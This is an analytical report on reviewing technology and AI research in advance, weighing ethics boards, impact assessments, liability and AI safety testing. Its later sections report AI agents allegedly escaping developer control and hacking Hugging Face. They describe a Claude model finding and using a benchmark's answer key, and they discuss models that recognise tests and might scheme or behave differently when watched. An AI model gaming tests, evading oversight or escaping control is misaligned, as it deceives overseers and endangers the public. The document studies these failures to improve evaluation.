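Nobody has established how much of the violence Facebook caused. UN investigators called the company's response slow and ineffective, but they also said someone still needed to examine how far posts had led to violence. Myanmar's army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, so it might well have attacked in 2017 even without Facebook.

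Bush gives the same warning about aid, where a change in the level of violence may have nothing to do with the project. Researchers will rarely be able to settle the cause with statistics, because wars are rare. Suppose civil war breaks out in 4% of countries in an average year, and a technology raises this to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to observe about 6,700 country-years with the technology and as many without it. With about 200 countries in the world, this would take nearly 70 years, and the comparison would require that nothing else that affects war changed in the meantime.

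The answer also depends on what researchers count as peace. Giovanardi compares several measures. One index of political violence covers how deadly the violence is, how much danger civilians face, how widely it spreads and how many armed groups take part. He notes that unmanned weapons could spread fighting over a larger area while making it less deadly. A broader index of "positive peace" includes press freedom and control of corruption, which counts of bombings and battles do not measure.

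These are good reasons not to treat a peace assessment as proof that a technology will cause a war, and a regulator would need much stronger evidence to ban a useful product. They matter less for choosing precautions. If people who know a country can describe a plausible route from a product to violence, and a cheap safeguard would block it, a company has enough reason to add it. Bush himself calls the method more of an art than a hard science. He wants the people who use it, including local communities, to choose their own indicators, which makes the results more relevant but harder to compare.

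### The unrest model and the people it watches

The hypothetical partners could carry out a peace assessment before collecting any posts, starting with what would happen if they built nothing. They should take both the possible benefits and the possible harms seriously. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence and Peacebuilding* (2025), based on more than 600 articles, reports that people already use AI to improve early warning of conflict, to expand repression and to monitor civilians.

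An assessor would also consider how people might respond to the forecasts. Organisers who learn that a ministry is watching public posts may move to private channels. The forecasts would become less accurate, and the ministry might demand access to private messages. If police block every peaceful march, some opponents may turn to violence. A hostile foreign government could also buy the forecasts and spread rumours in the cities where the model predicts trouble.

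Mass arrests might well reduce riots, so an assessor who counted only riots could mistake repression for peace. Bush's list of possible indicators also includes disappearances, arrests without probable cause and freedom of the media.

The partners would probably not have to do any of this. Article 36 would not apply to a forecast for the police. EU authorities can require a licence to export a surveillance tool that a buyer might use for internal repression, but that rule covers tools specially designed for covert surveillance of people, and a model that produces only city-wide totals might not count.

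The partners could publish the forecasts instead of selling them, so that mediators, journalists and protest organisers would see the same numbers as the police. But the ministries that most worried the partners would then get the forecasts for free.

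## The case for reviewing the direction of research itself

Most reviewers of the hypothetical unrest model would take it for granted that somebody should be forecasting unrest. Supporters of reviewing the direction of research want someone to question that choice. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The largest effects of a technology depend on what people choose to pursue, more than on how carefully they pursue it.
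2. The usual reviews begin after somebody has made that choice.
3. So a project can pass all of them without anyone having to justify the choice.
4. Reviewers could judge some of these choices well enough to improve them, at an acceptable cost.
5. So somebody should review the choices that matter most.

The first premise is plausible but has exceptions. A team building a model to read X-rays and a team building one to pick faces out of a crowd may use similar methods and take equal care, yet their work will affect a city very differently. However, Facebook could have reduced the harm in Myanmar by hiring more Burmese speakers, without abandoning social media.

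### How a project can pass every review

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) support the third step with a satire, *A Mulching Proposal*, in which an invented company turns lonely old people into food. An algorithm finds them through their social media data and photographs, and drones collect them. The researchers then audit the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, three common standards in AI ethics.

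At first the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men and at most a third of any other group. After the company adds more data, the rate for white cisgender men stays the same and the rates for everyone else rise, so the algorithm selects between 41% and 57% of every group, which counts as fairer. The drones now give each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) applies the same satire to AI alignment, with a model that selects victims according to the values of whichever society uses it.

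A real ethics committee would refuse to approve murder, so the satire shows only that a system can meet those three standards and still be indefensible. Real projects have more ordinary purposes, which reviewers can more easily overlook.

A safety evaluator starts with an existing model. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) covers how to evaluate AI for diplomacy if governments adopt it, and concedes that better evaluation could also improve systems for coercion. It recommends that evaluators specify whose objectives an evaluation represents. This would at least put the purpose on record, but evaluators would still have no say in whether anyone should build the system.

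An ethics panel reviews proposals for particular projects. Stanford's panel questioned project designs but eventually supported every project it reviewed in its first year. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that researchers who submitted theoretical papers could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. Each team answered only for its own paper, so nobody had to defend the direction of a whole field.

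An impact assessor starts with a planned use, and checks for dual use can also leave the purpose of the research unquestioned. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use in language research as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. They deliberately exclude work whose main use is harmful, such as predicting reoffending. Their checklist is therefore for researchers concerned about how others might use their work, and someone who objects to the original purpose would need a different one.

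Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, warn that researchers in their own field, responsible AI, may also treat AI systems as inevitable and fail to ask whether a technical solution is justifiable at all. Other AI researchers seldom have to answer that question either. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that machine-learning papers usually justify a project by the needs of other machine-learning researchers, and that almost none explain its connection to a social need as rigorously as readers expect the technical parts to be explained.

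The second premise has partial exceptions, such as the first steps of Leslie's template and of HUDERIA, the social-value requirement in China's AI ethics rules, the legal review of new weapons, and the no-action option in Bush's method. But the people judging the choice often belong to the organisation that made it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of why timing matters. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

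In the first month, the professor behind the unrest model could easily switch to another topic. Nobody would know how the ministry used the model until five years later, when the company might have 50 employees and a contract, and the ministry might have reorganised its police around the weekly forecast.

The dilemma gives supporters of early review a good reason to act before a technology becomes entrenched, but it also implies that early reviewers will not know enough about its effects. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several options open, move in small steps and favour technologies that they could easily correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A reviewer can therefore ask how soon people would notice that a research direction was a mistake, and how hard it would be to stop. These questions are easier to answer than what the technology will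 do to society in 20 years.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a €100 million programme will turn out to be a mistake. If it commits all the money at the start, its expected loss is €30 million. If it pays in five equal stages and would notice the mistake after two, its expected loss is €12 million. Paying in stages is worthwhile if it adds less than €18 million to the programme's costs, even before counting harm to the public.

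*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. Regulators have coped fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine may burn fuel differently, for example, but chemists already understand the pollutants. Engineers have also built several layers of protection into aircraft and nuclear plants. Regulators have had more trouble when a technology causes harm in a new way, when its risk depends on how people and governments respond, or when its abilities are broad and poorly defined.

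Much of AI seems to belong in the difficult group. A general-purpose model has broad, poorly defined abilities, and the danger of the unrest model depends almost entirely on how a government responds. So the dilemma is probably still serious for AI, even if it is less so for car engines.

### Responsible innovation

In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed an influential framework for responsible innovation. It sets out four requirements for researchers and the institutions that fund and govern them.

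| Demand | What it involves | A question for the unrest partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipation** | Exploring what could happen, including effects nobody intends | What might a frightened government do with the forecasts? |
| **Reflection** | Examining one's own purposes, motives and assumptions | Why is protest the thing to predict? |
| **Inclusion** | Listening to the public and to others with a stake | What do people who organise marches think? |
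| **Responsiveness** | Changing direction or pace as a result | What answer would make the partners stop? |

Responsiveness is the most demanding of the four, since a team could do the other three and still build exactly what it had planned.

Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, want people to reflect on the purposes of science as well as its products. Genus and Stirling see a risk that, in practice, institutions will spend more effort on how to pursue an existing direction than on which direction to choose. They complain that EU programmes typically begin with a technology already under development and then look for social problems it might solve. A funder that began with the problem might fund something else.

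They also think the framework doesn't address power enough. Collingridge wanted different interest groups to share power over technology, each with a veto. Under responsible innovation, a funder can listen carefully to protest organisers and then ignore them.

### Ways to review a direction

A funder could review a whole research programme before inviting proposals, while the aim is still easy to change. Reviewers would compare the programme's aim with other uses of the same money, including not running the programme. This would take less work than asking every project to justify the same aim. But it would not affect companies that fund research from their own revenue.

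Funders could also pay in stages, as in the €100 million example, and require evidence of social benefit before each payment. Genus and Stirling conclude from Collingridge's work that governments should avoid heavily subsidising a favoured technology and should keep alternatives viable. In AI, this might mean reserving some public computing power for unfashionable methods.

A third proposal, often called differential technology development, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes society's resilience to AI misuse and malfunctions among its four areas of safety research. Funders can support this work without banning anything. But the two kinds of technology are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people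 who exploit them. It may sometimes be easier to control who gets a tool first, for example by giving it to defenders several months before anyone else.

Members of the public could also discuss research directions, perhaps in an assembly chosen by lot. Genus and Stirling note that such exercises have often remained marginal, with the key decisions made elsewhere and sometimes earlier. They add that Collingridge never explained how to identify in advance the people a technology will affect. An assembly would probably be more useful if it met before a funder set its budget and the funder had to respond publicly to its recommendations.

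### The argument over general intelligence

The largest current dispute about research direction concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should not organise itself around this aim.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" identifies six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. People who use the term appear to agree on a goal when they do not. Vague goals lead to experiments that cannot fail. Researchers present political choices as technical ones, and they rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. They also exclude communities and other disciplines from setting goals. In the sixth trap, the "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal with too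 little merit because of luck or incentives.

Choosing a definition of AGI involves deciding whose needs matter. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An AI tutor that greatly helped poor children might do little to meet either definition.

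Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI research pursue many specific goals instead of one, and that outsiders have a larger role in choosing them. They also suggest dividing computing power more evenly among different approaches. Opponents could reply that AGI only needs a better definition, and that some researchers have already separated it into levels and specified the risks at each. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this might work, but they argue that people value AGI precisely because it offers a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

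Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is hard to disagree with, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and any company could claim to be pursuing it already. Their demand for specific goals is more useful, because outsiders could check whether a project had met them. General-purpose models have improved greatly since the paper appeared, so generality now looks like a more promising engineering approach than its critics suggested, but this does not settle whether society should want it or who should decide.

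### Objections to steering research

#### Nobody can foresee discoveries

This objection is to the fourth premise, that reviewers could judge research directions well enough to improve them. Kaffee and colleagues cite an argument by Marchant and Pope that nobody can predict which scientific advances will have harmful uses. Experts can also misjudge which research is promising. For decades, researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and a panel of senior scientists might well have agreed with them.

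Reviewers can also underestimate the harm of rejecting a technology. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes about 35 early deaths and a projected 4,000 cancer deaths to the Chernobyl accident, and cites an estimate that US coal-fired power caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. A panel that blocked nuclear plants because of their dangers could have caused deaths if utilities had burned more coal instead.

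Supporters of review can reply that they want to examine purposes, which people often state openly, and don't need to predict discoveries. A funder that asks for a system to forecast riots has already stated its purpose. This reply works well for applied research but poorly for mathematics or basic science, where nobody may have a use in mind. The nuclear example is also a good reason to require reviewers to compare a research direction with the research likely to replace it. With these limits, the fourth premise seems defensible for some large applied programmes, though it is far from proven.

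#### Researchers need freedom

Some constitutions protect freedom of research, and US scientists have long received public money while keeping considerable autonomy. Marchant and Pope warn that interest groups could misuse laws against particular kinds of research. For instance, a government might forbid studies of its own police. This objection also concerns the fourth premise, because lost freedom is one of the drawbacks of review.

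The best reply is that many researchers already can't choose their topics freely. Funders decide which problems to pay for, and companies own most of the computing power needed for the largest models. Requiring funders to explain their aims would restrict researchers much less than a ban, and might even give them more choice. The objection is still strong against letting a government committee forbid lines of inquiry.

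#### Rivals will go ahead

One laboratory's decision to stop would make little difference if another would build the same system next month. This challenges the first premise, at least when supporters apply it to a single developer. Marchant and Pope add that a ban on a research direction is hard to enforce across borders.

However, rivals sometimes pursue a technology because a competitor is already pursuing it. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought competition could reduce the number of options, because competitors concentrate on improving one technology and stop exploring others. A leading company or a large funder may therefore start a race that would otherwise have begun much later. Stopping would help less if many rivals were close behind, so the objection that others would do the work anyway is strongest for popular, profitable technologies and weaker for a specialised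 programme with one main customer.

#### Directions emerge from many small choices

The second premise is about a choice of direction made before the reviews begin, but sometimes nobody makes that choice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research attributing much of deep learning's revival in the 2010s to the availability of hardware suited to doing many calculations at once. No panel chose that direction, and it is hard to say when one could have reviewed it.

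Individual researchers do make some of the small choices deliberately. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, with 48 complete responses, about 23% of respondents said they limited misuse mainly by picking tasks they thought were safe, but they did not explain how they recognised a safe task. Another 32% took no steps to limit misuse. Reviewing every small choice would be impractical.

Some choices influence far more work than others, and a large funding call or a company's annual computing budget is easy enough to find. When a direction emerges gradually, a single early review would not be enough, and reviewers would have to reassess it as the field grew. This is close to the continuing public debate that Collingridge wanted.

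### Who chose to predict unrest

A professor or a product manager chose the problem in the invented case, but in a real case a US intelligence agency, IARPA, chose it. IARPA's *Open Source Indicators* describes a programme that would use publicly available data to anticipate significant events, including riots, political crises, disease outbreaks and resource shortages. The agency invited proposals in August 2011, and Weinberger's *U.S. Spy Agency to Use Twitter to Forecast Unrest* describes academics and businesses scrambling to meet the deadline.

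One of the three lead contractors was Virginia Tech, whose team built EMBERS, a system that combined news, blogs, tweets, food prices and other data to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) lists the agency's five targets for the third year, none of which measured what happened to protesters. The targets included an average warning of seven days, 80% of forecasts coming true, and 80% of events being forecast. EMBERS gave nearly ten days' warning, 87% of its forecasts came true, and it forecast 79% of events.

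IARPA's *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Program* justifies the programme largely by saying that few existing methods combined several kinds of public data to anticipate unexpected events. IARPA made the same argument for Mercury, a later programme to forecast events in Arabic-speaking countries from foreign signals intelligence, and again promised to "fill this gap". A gap in methods means that the work would be new, which doesn't show that anyone should do it.

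Muthiah and colleagues defended the purpose of forecasting protests. They argued that a government that learns what citizens are angry about could respond before people need to march, and that a dictator with better information might agree to a peaceful transition. They accepted that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse the forecasts, but thought the remedy was accountable government, "not outlawing science". The argument is serious, but they published it after the system had been running for nearly four years, and the people whose protests it forecast could not vote out the agency that paid for it.

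A reviewer in 2011 could have compared several ways to use the same data. In 2014, EMBERS detected Venezuelan protests over a toilet paper shortage. A team with a different aim might have tried to forecast the shortage itself, so that suppliers could respond. That year, Mexican police also opened fire on students, and 43 went missing. EMBERS forecast the large protests that followed, but a human rights group might have preferred a system that forecast police violence.

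The agency might still have chosen to forecast riots after considering these alternatives, and such forecasts can save lives. But before any contractor had started, a reviewer of the whole programme could have proposed removing riots from the list of events to forecast and keeping disease outbreaks and shortages. An ethics committee at Virginia Tech would have seen only one team's plan for meeting the agency's aims.

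## The case against review in advance

Critics of advance review argue that reviewers become too cautious because they hear about the harm from projects they approve, but never about the good that a delayed or rejected project would have done. If a reviewer had talked IARPA out of forecasting riots, for example, nobody would have found out whether the decision had helped some protesters escape arrest or led to deaths that an early warning would have prevented.

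### The cost of waiting

Pearce's *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* (2026) describes a catastrophe in medical research "measured not in headlines but in absences", such as patients who never received a treatment. If ethics boards delay 100 trials by two months each, and ten of those trials lead to treatments that each save 600 lives a year, 1,000 people die because of the delay. Their families cannot know this, whereas the families of five people killed by a badly run trial know whom to blame.

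The physician Simon Whitney argues in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) that IRBs worked more efficiently before 1998. According to Undark (2024), a congressional inquiry in 1998 concluded that the government could suspend federally funded research at institutions that broke the rules or might have broken them. Researchers can lose years of work in a suspension, so boards had good reason to be cautious. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book describes a 2009 study in which Rob Knight used cotton swabs to see how skin bacteria move between people. His board worried that the volunteers would catch AIDS, and did not listen when he explained that this was impossible.

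Defenders of review can reply that the harm it prevents is just as hard to see. If a researcher drops a dangerous procedure because she expects the board to refuse it, there are no victims to count. Heterodox Academy, which criticizes overlong consent forms, thinks IRBs have surely prevented some unnecessary harm, though this is hard to prove. The figure of 1,000 deaths also depends on every day of review delaying the treatment by a day, which is wrong if the researchers were still waiting for money or drug supplies.

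### Evidence from ethics boards

The law professor Carl Schneider criticizes institutional review boards (IRBs) in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). He told Inside Higher Ed that the IRB system is "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". In his view, boards review more research in more detail than they can handle, answer to nobody, and do little that clearly helps research subjects.

There is good evidence that review boards are inconsistent. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one hospital improvement study through 14 boards. Twelve used a faster procedure and two held a full meeting. Eleven required documented consent and three did not. But the boards took only 14 days on average to approve the study, while the local researchers took 45 days to apply. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear regulations may have slowed the applications.

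Other studies found longer delays. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites a median of 216 days from a study's kickoff call to approval by a central board, though that probably includes time the researchers spent preparing. He also cites a "Real-Time IRB" project that cut the time boards took from 63 days to 18.8. That reduction is strong evidence that boards had been causing delay, but it also shows that institutions can remove much of that delay without abolishing review.

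Min-Fu Tsan, a critic of Pearce, replied that a rule requiring federally funded studies at several sites to use a single review board had already ended the delays from duplicate reviews. Pearce responded by citing later studies in which the rule often moved the burden elsewhere or increased it.

A review can be slow without being thorough. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. Boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. Critics can fairly say that approval gives false assurance, since a patient would probably assume that the board had weighed the risks. Supporters can reply that boards should publish what they checked, and that patients would be no safer without any review.

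Studies of ethics review mostly measure time, paperwork and disagreement. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found 198 papers on ethics review, of which 147 assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the US Government Accountability Office called on federal agencies to examine how effective the boards are. The US has about 2,300 boards, and one of the agencies that oversee them aims for three or four routine inspections a year.

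Schneider is right that good evidence that boards protect people is scarce, but this does not show that they fail to. The researcher Chris Blattman agrees with many of Schneider's complaints but thinks he "goes much too far" on this point. To settle the question, somebody would have to compare similar projects with and without review, which the law rules out for most federally supported research on people.

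### Evidence from environmental reviews

The US government publishes better figures on environmental impact statements. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 of them. The median time from announcement to final version fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. The council's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2017)* (2019) found that final statements averaged 669 pages without appendices, with a median of 445. Under the council's regulations at the time, even an unusually complex statement was normally supposed to be under 300 pages, but only a quarter were that short.

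In June the EPA (2026), the federal environment agency, used figures like these to support a proposed two-year deadline for statements and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex cases. It said the average statement takes four years. The average is well above the median because a few statements take more than a decade.

Defenders of environmental review point out that about 99% of reviews take a shorter form. The official timelines also include pauses for any reason, such as a change of plan or a loss of funding, and the council did not try to identify the causes of delay. The Center for Progressive Reform concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause. Faster reviews may also lead to more lawsuits. R Street (2021), a think tank that generally favours less regulation, found that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely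 as others to face a lawsuit, though that may partly be because logging is controversial. None of these figures measures how well the reviews protected rivers or animals.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a dam is still useful after a two-year wait, whereas an AI model may be obsolete. A review that took 2.2 years would be close to a ban on new models. But AI reviews can be much faster. For example, China's ethics committees normally have to decide within 30 days.

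### Poor forecasts and paperwork

Critics also doubt that lawmakers can predict which AI systems will need review. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which did better when it had more time to think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, even though it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold.

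Rules about uses can instead cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

Large firms can absorb such costs more easily. A €200,000 assessment takes 10% of a €2 million budget but only 0.002% of a €10 billion one. The usual remedy is to exempt small firms, as the Texas bill did. This protects competition but leaves some systems unreviewed, and the software company behind the hypothetical unrest model might well be small enough to qualify. Supporters of review would prefer shorter forms for small firms, and fuller assessments only for uses that could seriously hurt someone.

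### Liability after harm

The main alternative to review in advance is to let people go ahead and make them pay for any harm they cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, and it usually knows its product better than a reviewer does.

Suppose a company's AI system has a 10% chance of causing €100 million of harm. Spending €3 million on safeguards would reduce the chance to 2%, and spending €6 million would reduce it to 1%. The company adds the cost of safeguards to the damages it expects to pay.

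| Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Company's expected cost if it pays in full | Company's expected cost if it can pay only €20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10 million | €10 million | €2 million |
| €3 million | €2 million | €5 million | €3.4 million |
| €6 million | €1 million | €7 million | €6.2 million |

A company that has to pay in full will spend €3 million, which is also the best choice for society. In general, it chooses the spending x that minimises

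x + p(x) × D

where p(x) is the chance of harm at that level of spending and D is the damages. If D equals the full harm, the company stops when another euro on safeguards would prevent less than a euro of expected harm.

The incentive fails if the harm is much larger than the company's assets. In the last column, the company does best by spending nothing, because it will go bankrupt before paying for most of the harm. An engineered pandemic could cause harm many times larger than the assets of even the largest developer.

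Liability also deters companies less when victims cannot trace the harm. A marcher whom the police arrest because of an unrest forecast, for example, may never learn that there was a forecast. If victims can prove who was responsible only one time in five, a rich company that causes €100 million of harm can expect to pay €20 million on average, the same as a company that is always traced but has only €20 million. A court could multiply the damages by five to make up for the untraced cases, but this would not help if the company could not pay.

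Liability is also a poor remedy for irreversible harm, because damages cannot bring back a dead patient. This is a reason to combine liability with review for the worst harms rather than to abandon liability, since the threat of a lawsuit may still prevent some deaths.

The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Either way it has to estimate the risks beforehand, so poor forecasts are a problem for liability too. Compulsory insurance would get money to more victims, but an insurer would probably want to inspect the system before setting a price, which would be a kind of advance review by a private company.

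### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta argues that this conduct is a public nuisance under state law. He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

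California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, as Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

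Bonta wants the San Francisco Superior Court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Florida had already sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

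### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the conduct of a large developer as a whole instead of reviewing each model. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

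They argue that some of the worst dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or hundreds of small models working together might do what none could do alone. Under their approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities and tendencies in any of its systems, and again before a decision likely to increase them substantially. Regulators would then not have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

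They also warn that a law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous property would give developers a reason not to look for it. But they do not reject checks in advance. They list duties ranging from disclosure to outside audits and oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's, without choosing among them.

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that there are too few leading developers for this to go unnoticed. They admit that they have no very good answer for smaller firms that might eventually build dangerous systems. Their proposal also leaves out specialised systems such as facial recognition, so it would not cover the unrest model.

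Supporters of binding rules want more than disclosure. The advocacy group ARI says that no US law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments. ARI (2026) also reported in August that the federal government was regularly preventing the release of advanced models based on unspecified criteria. Both critics and supporters of advance review could object to that, since a developer cannot prepare for a test without knowing the standard.

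### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU has already made concessions to some complaints about paperwork. Besides the rights assessments, the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's other duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The member states gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

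The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) says the changes should help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The European Commission had also argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports relief among banks, which use AI to judge creditworthiness. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. That figure covers a wider package, including changes to data protection and cookie rules, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the high-risk duties.

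In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) found industry complaining that deregulation was too slow and digital-rights groups that it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk rules excessive and thinks the EU has only delayed the problem, because companies will eventually face much the same demands.

Supporters of the original timetable can reply that missing standards justify delaying only the duties that depend on them, and that a benefits office does not need a technical standard to ask whom its system might hurt. Applicants and claimants will now wait 16 months longer for these protections. The postponement also delays evidence that might settle the argument, since nobody can measure what the assessments cost or prevent until organisations have to carry them out.

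## Can tests and forecasts predict what happens in use?

Anyone who reviews an AI project in advance has to infer its effects from limited evidence. A tester sees a few thousand runs, an ethics committee reads a plan, and an impact assessor studies a system that nobody has used yet. Supporters of advance review think this evidence is good enough to catch many serious problems. Critics think it is often too limited, or too unlike real use, to justify the confidence people place in a passing result.

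The critics' case has become stronger for tests of general-purpose models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release, which leaves governments facing a version of Collingridge's dilemma.

### Where the inference goes wrong

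A test can measure the wrong thing. Researchers use BrowseComp to measure how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had identified the questions as likely test questions, worked out which test they came from, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Differential* that the score then reflects skill at exploiting the test as well as skill at research. It is therefore a weaker guide to how well the model would handle a customer's question that has no answer key.

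A sound test can still mislead if its setting differs from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. Testers who only asked questions would have had a poor idea of how the model responds to people who state an opinion.

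People can also draw a stronger conclusion than the result supports. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, and a developer who concludes that it will scheme less than 10% of the time in use. That follows only if the model behaves much the same in both settings. They define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is the rate in conditions like real use. If other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. The model passed the test and would still break the developer's limit.

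More runs do not solve this problem if testers look only at the average. Suppose they send two models harmful requests, half in obvious tests and half in realistic conversations. One model refuses every request in the tests and none in the conversations. The other refuses half the requests in each setting. Both refuse 50% overall, although the first would be much more dangerous in use. Testers can tell them apart only by comparing the two settings.

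A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. Tests are much weaker evidence that a model rarely deceives people, because it could behave differently when it recognises a test. For some tests, such as programming contests, nobody can say what the equivalent real use would be, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would leave the size of the gap between behaviour in the test and in use undetermined.

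### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts and in patterns of activity inside the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues stress that the term does not imply consciousness. The safety question is whether signs of a test change what the model does.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Other published figures are lower, mainly because they count different things.

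| Model | Share | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5.2, before release** | 96% | Cases where the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation |
| **Claude Mythos 5.2** | 43% | Audit transcripts where internal signs of awareness were linked to a specific choice |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 36% | The same |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 35% | The same |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 32% | The same |
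| **Claude Opus 4.7** | About 9% | Transcripts of one alignment evaluation where the model put its awareness into words |

The 96% figure leaves testers with very few runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs, and mentions this possibility in 96% of them. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If only the other 40 runs are a fair guide to real use, the upper bound rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may not be a fair guide, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

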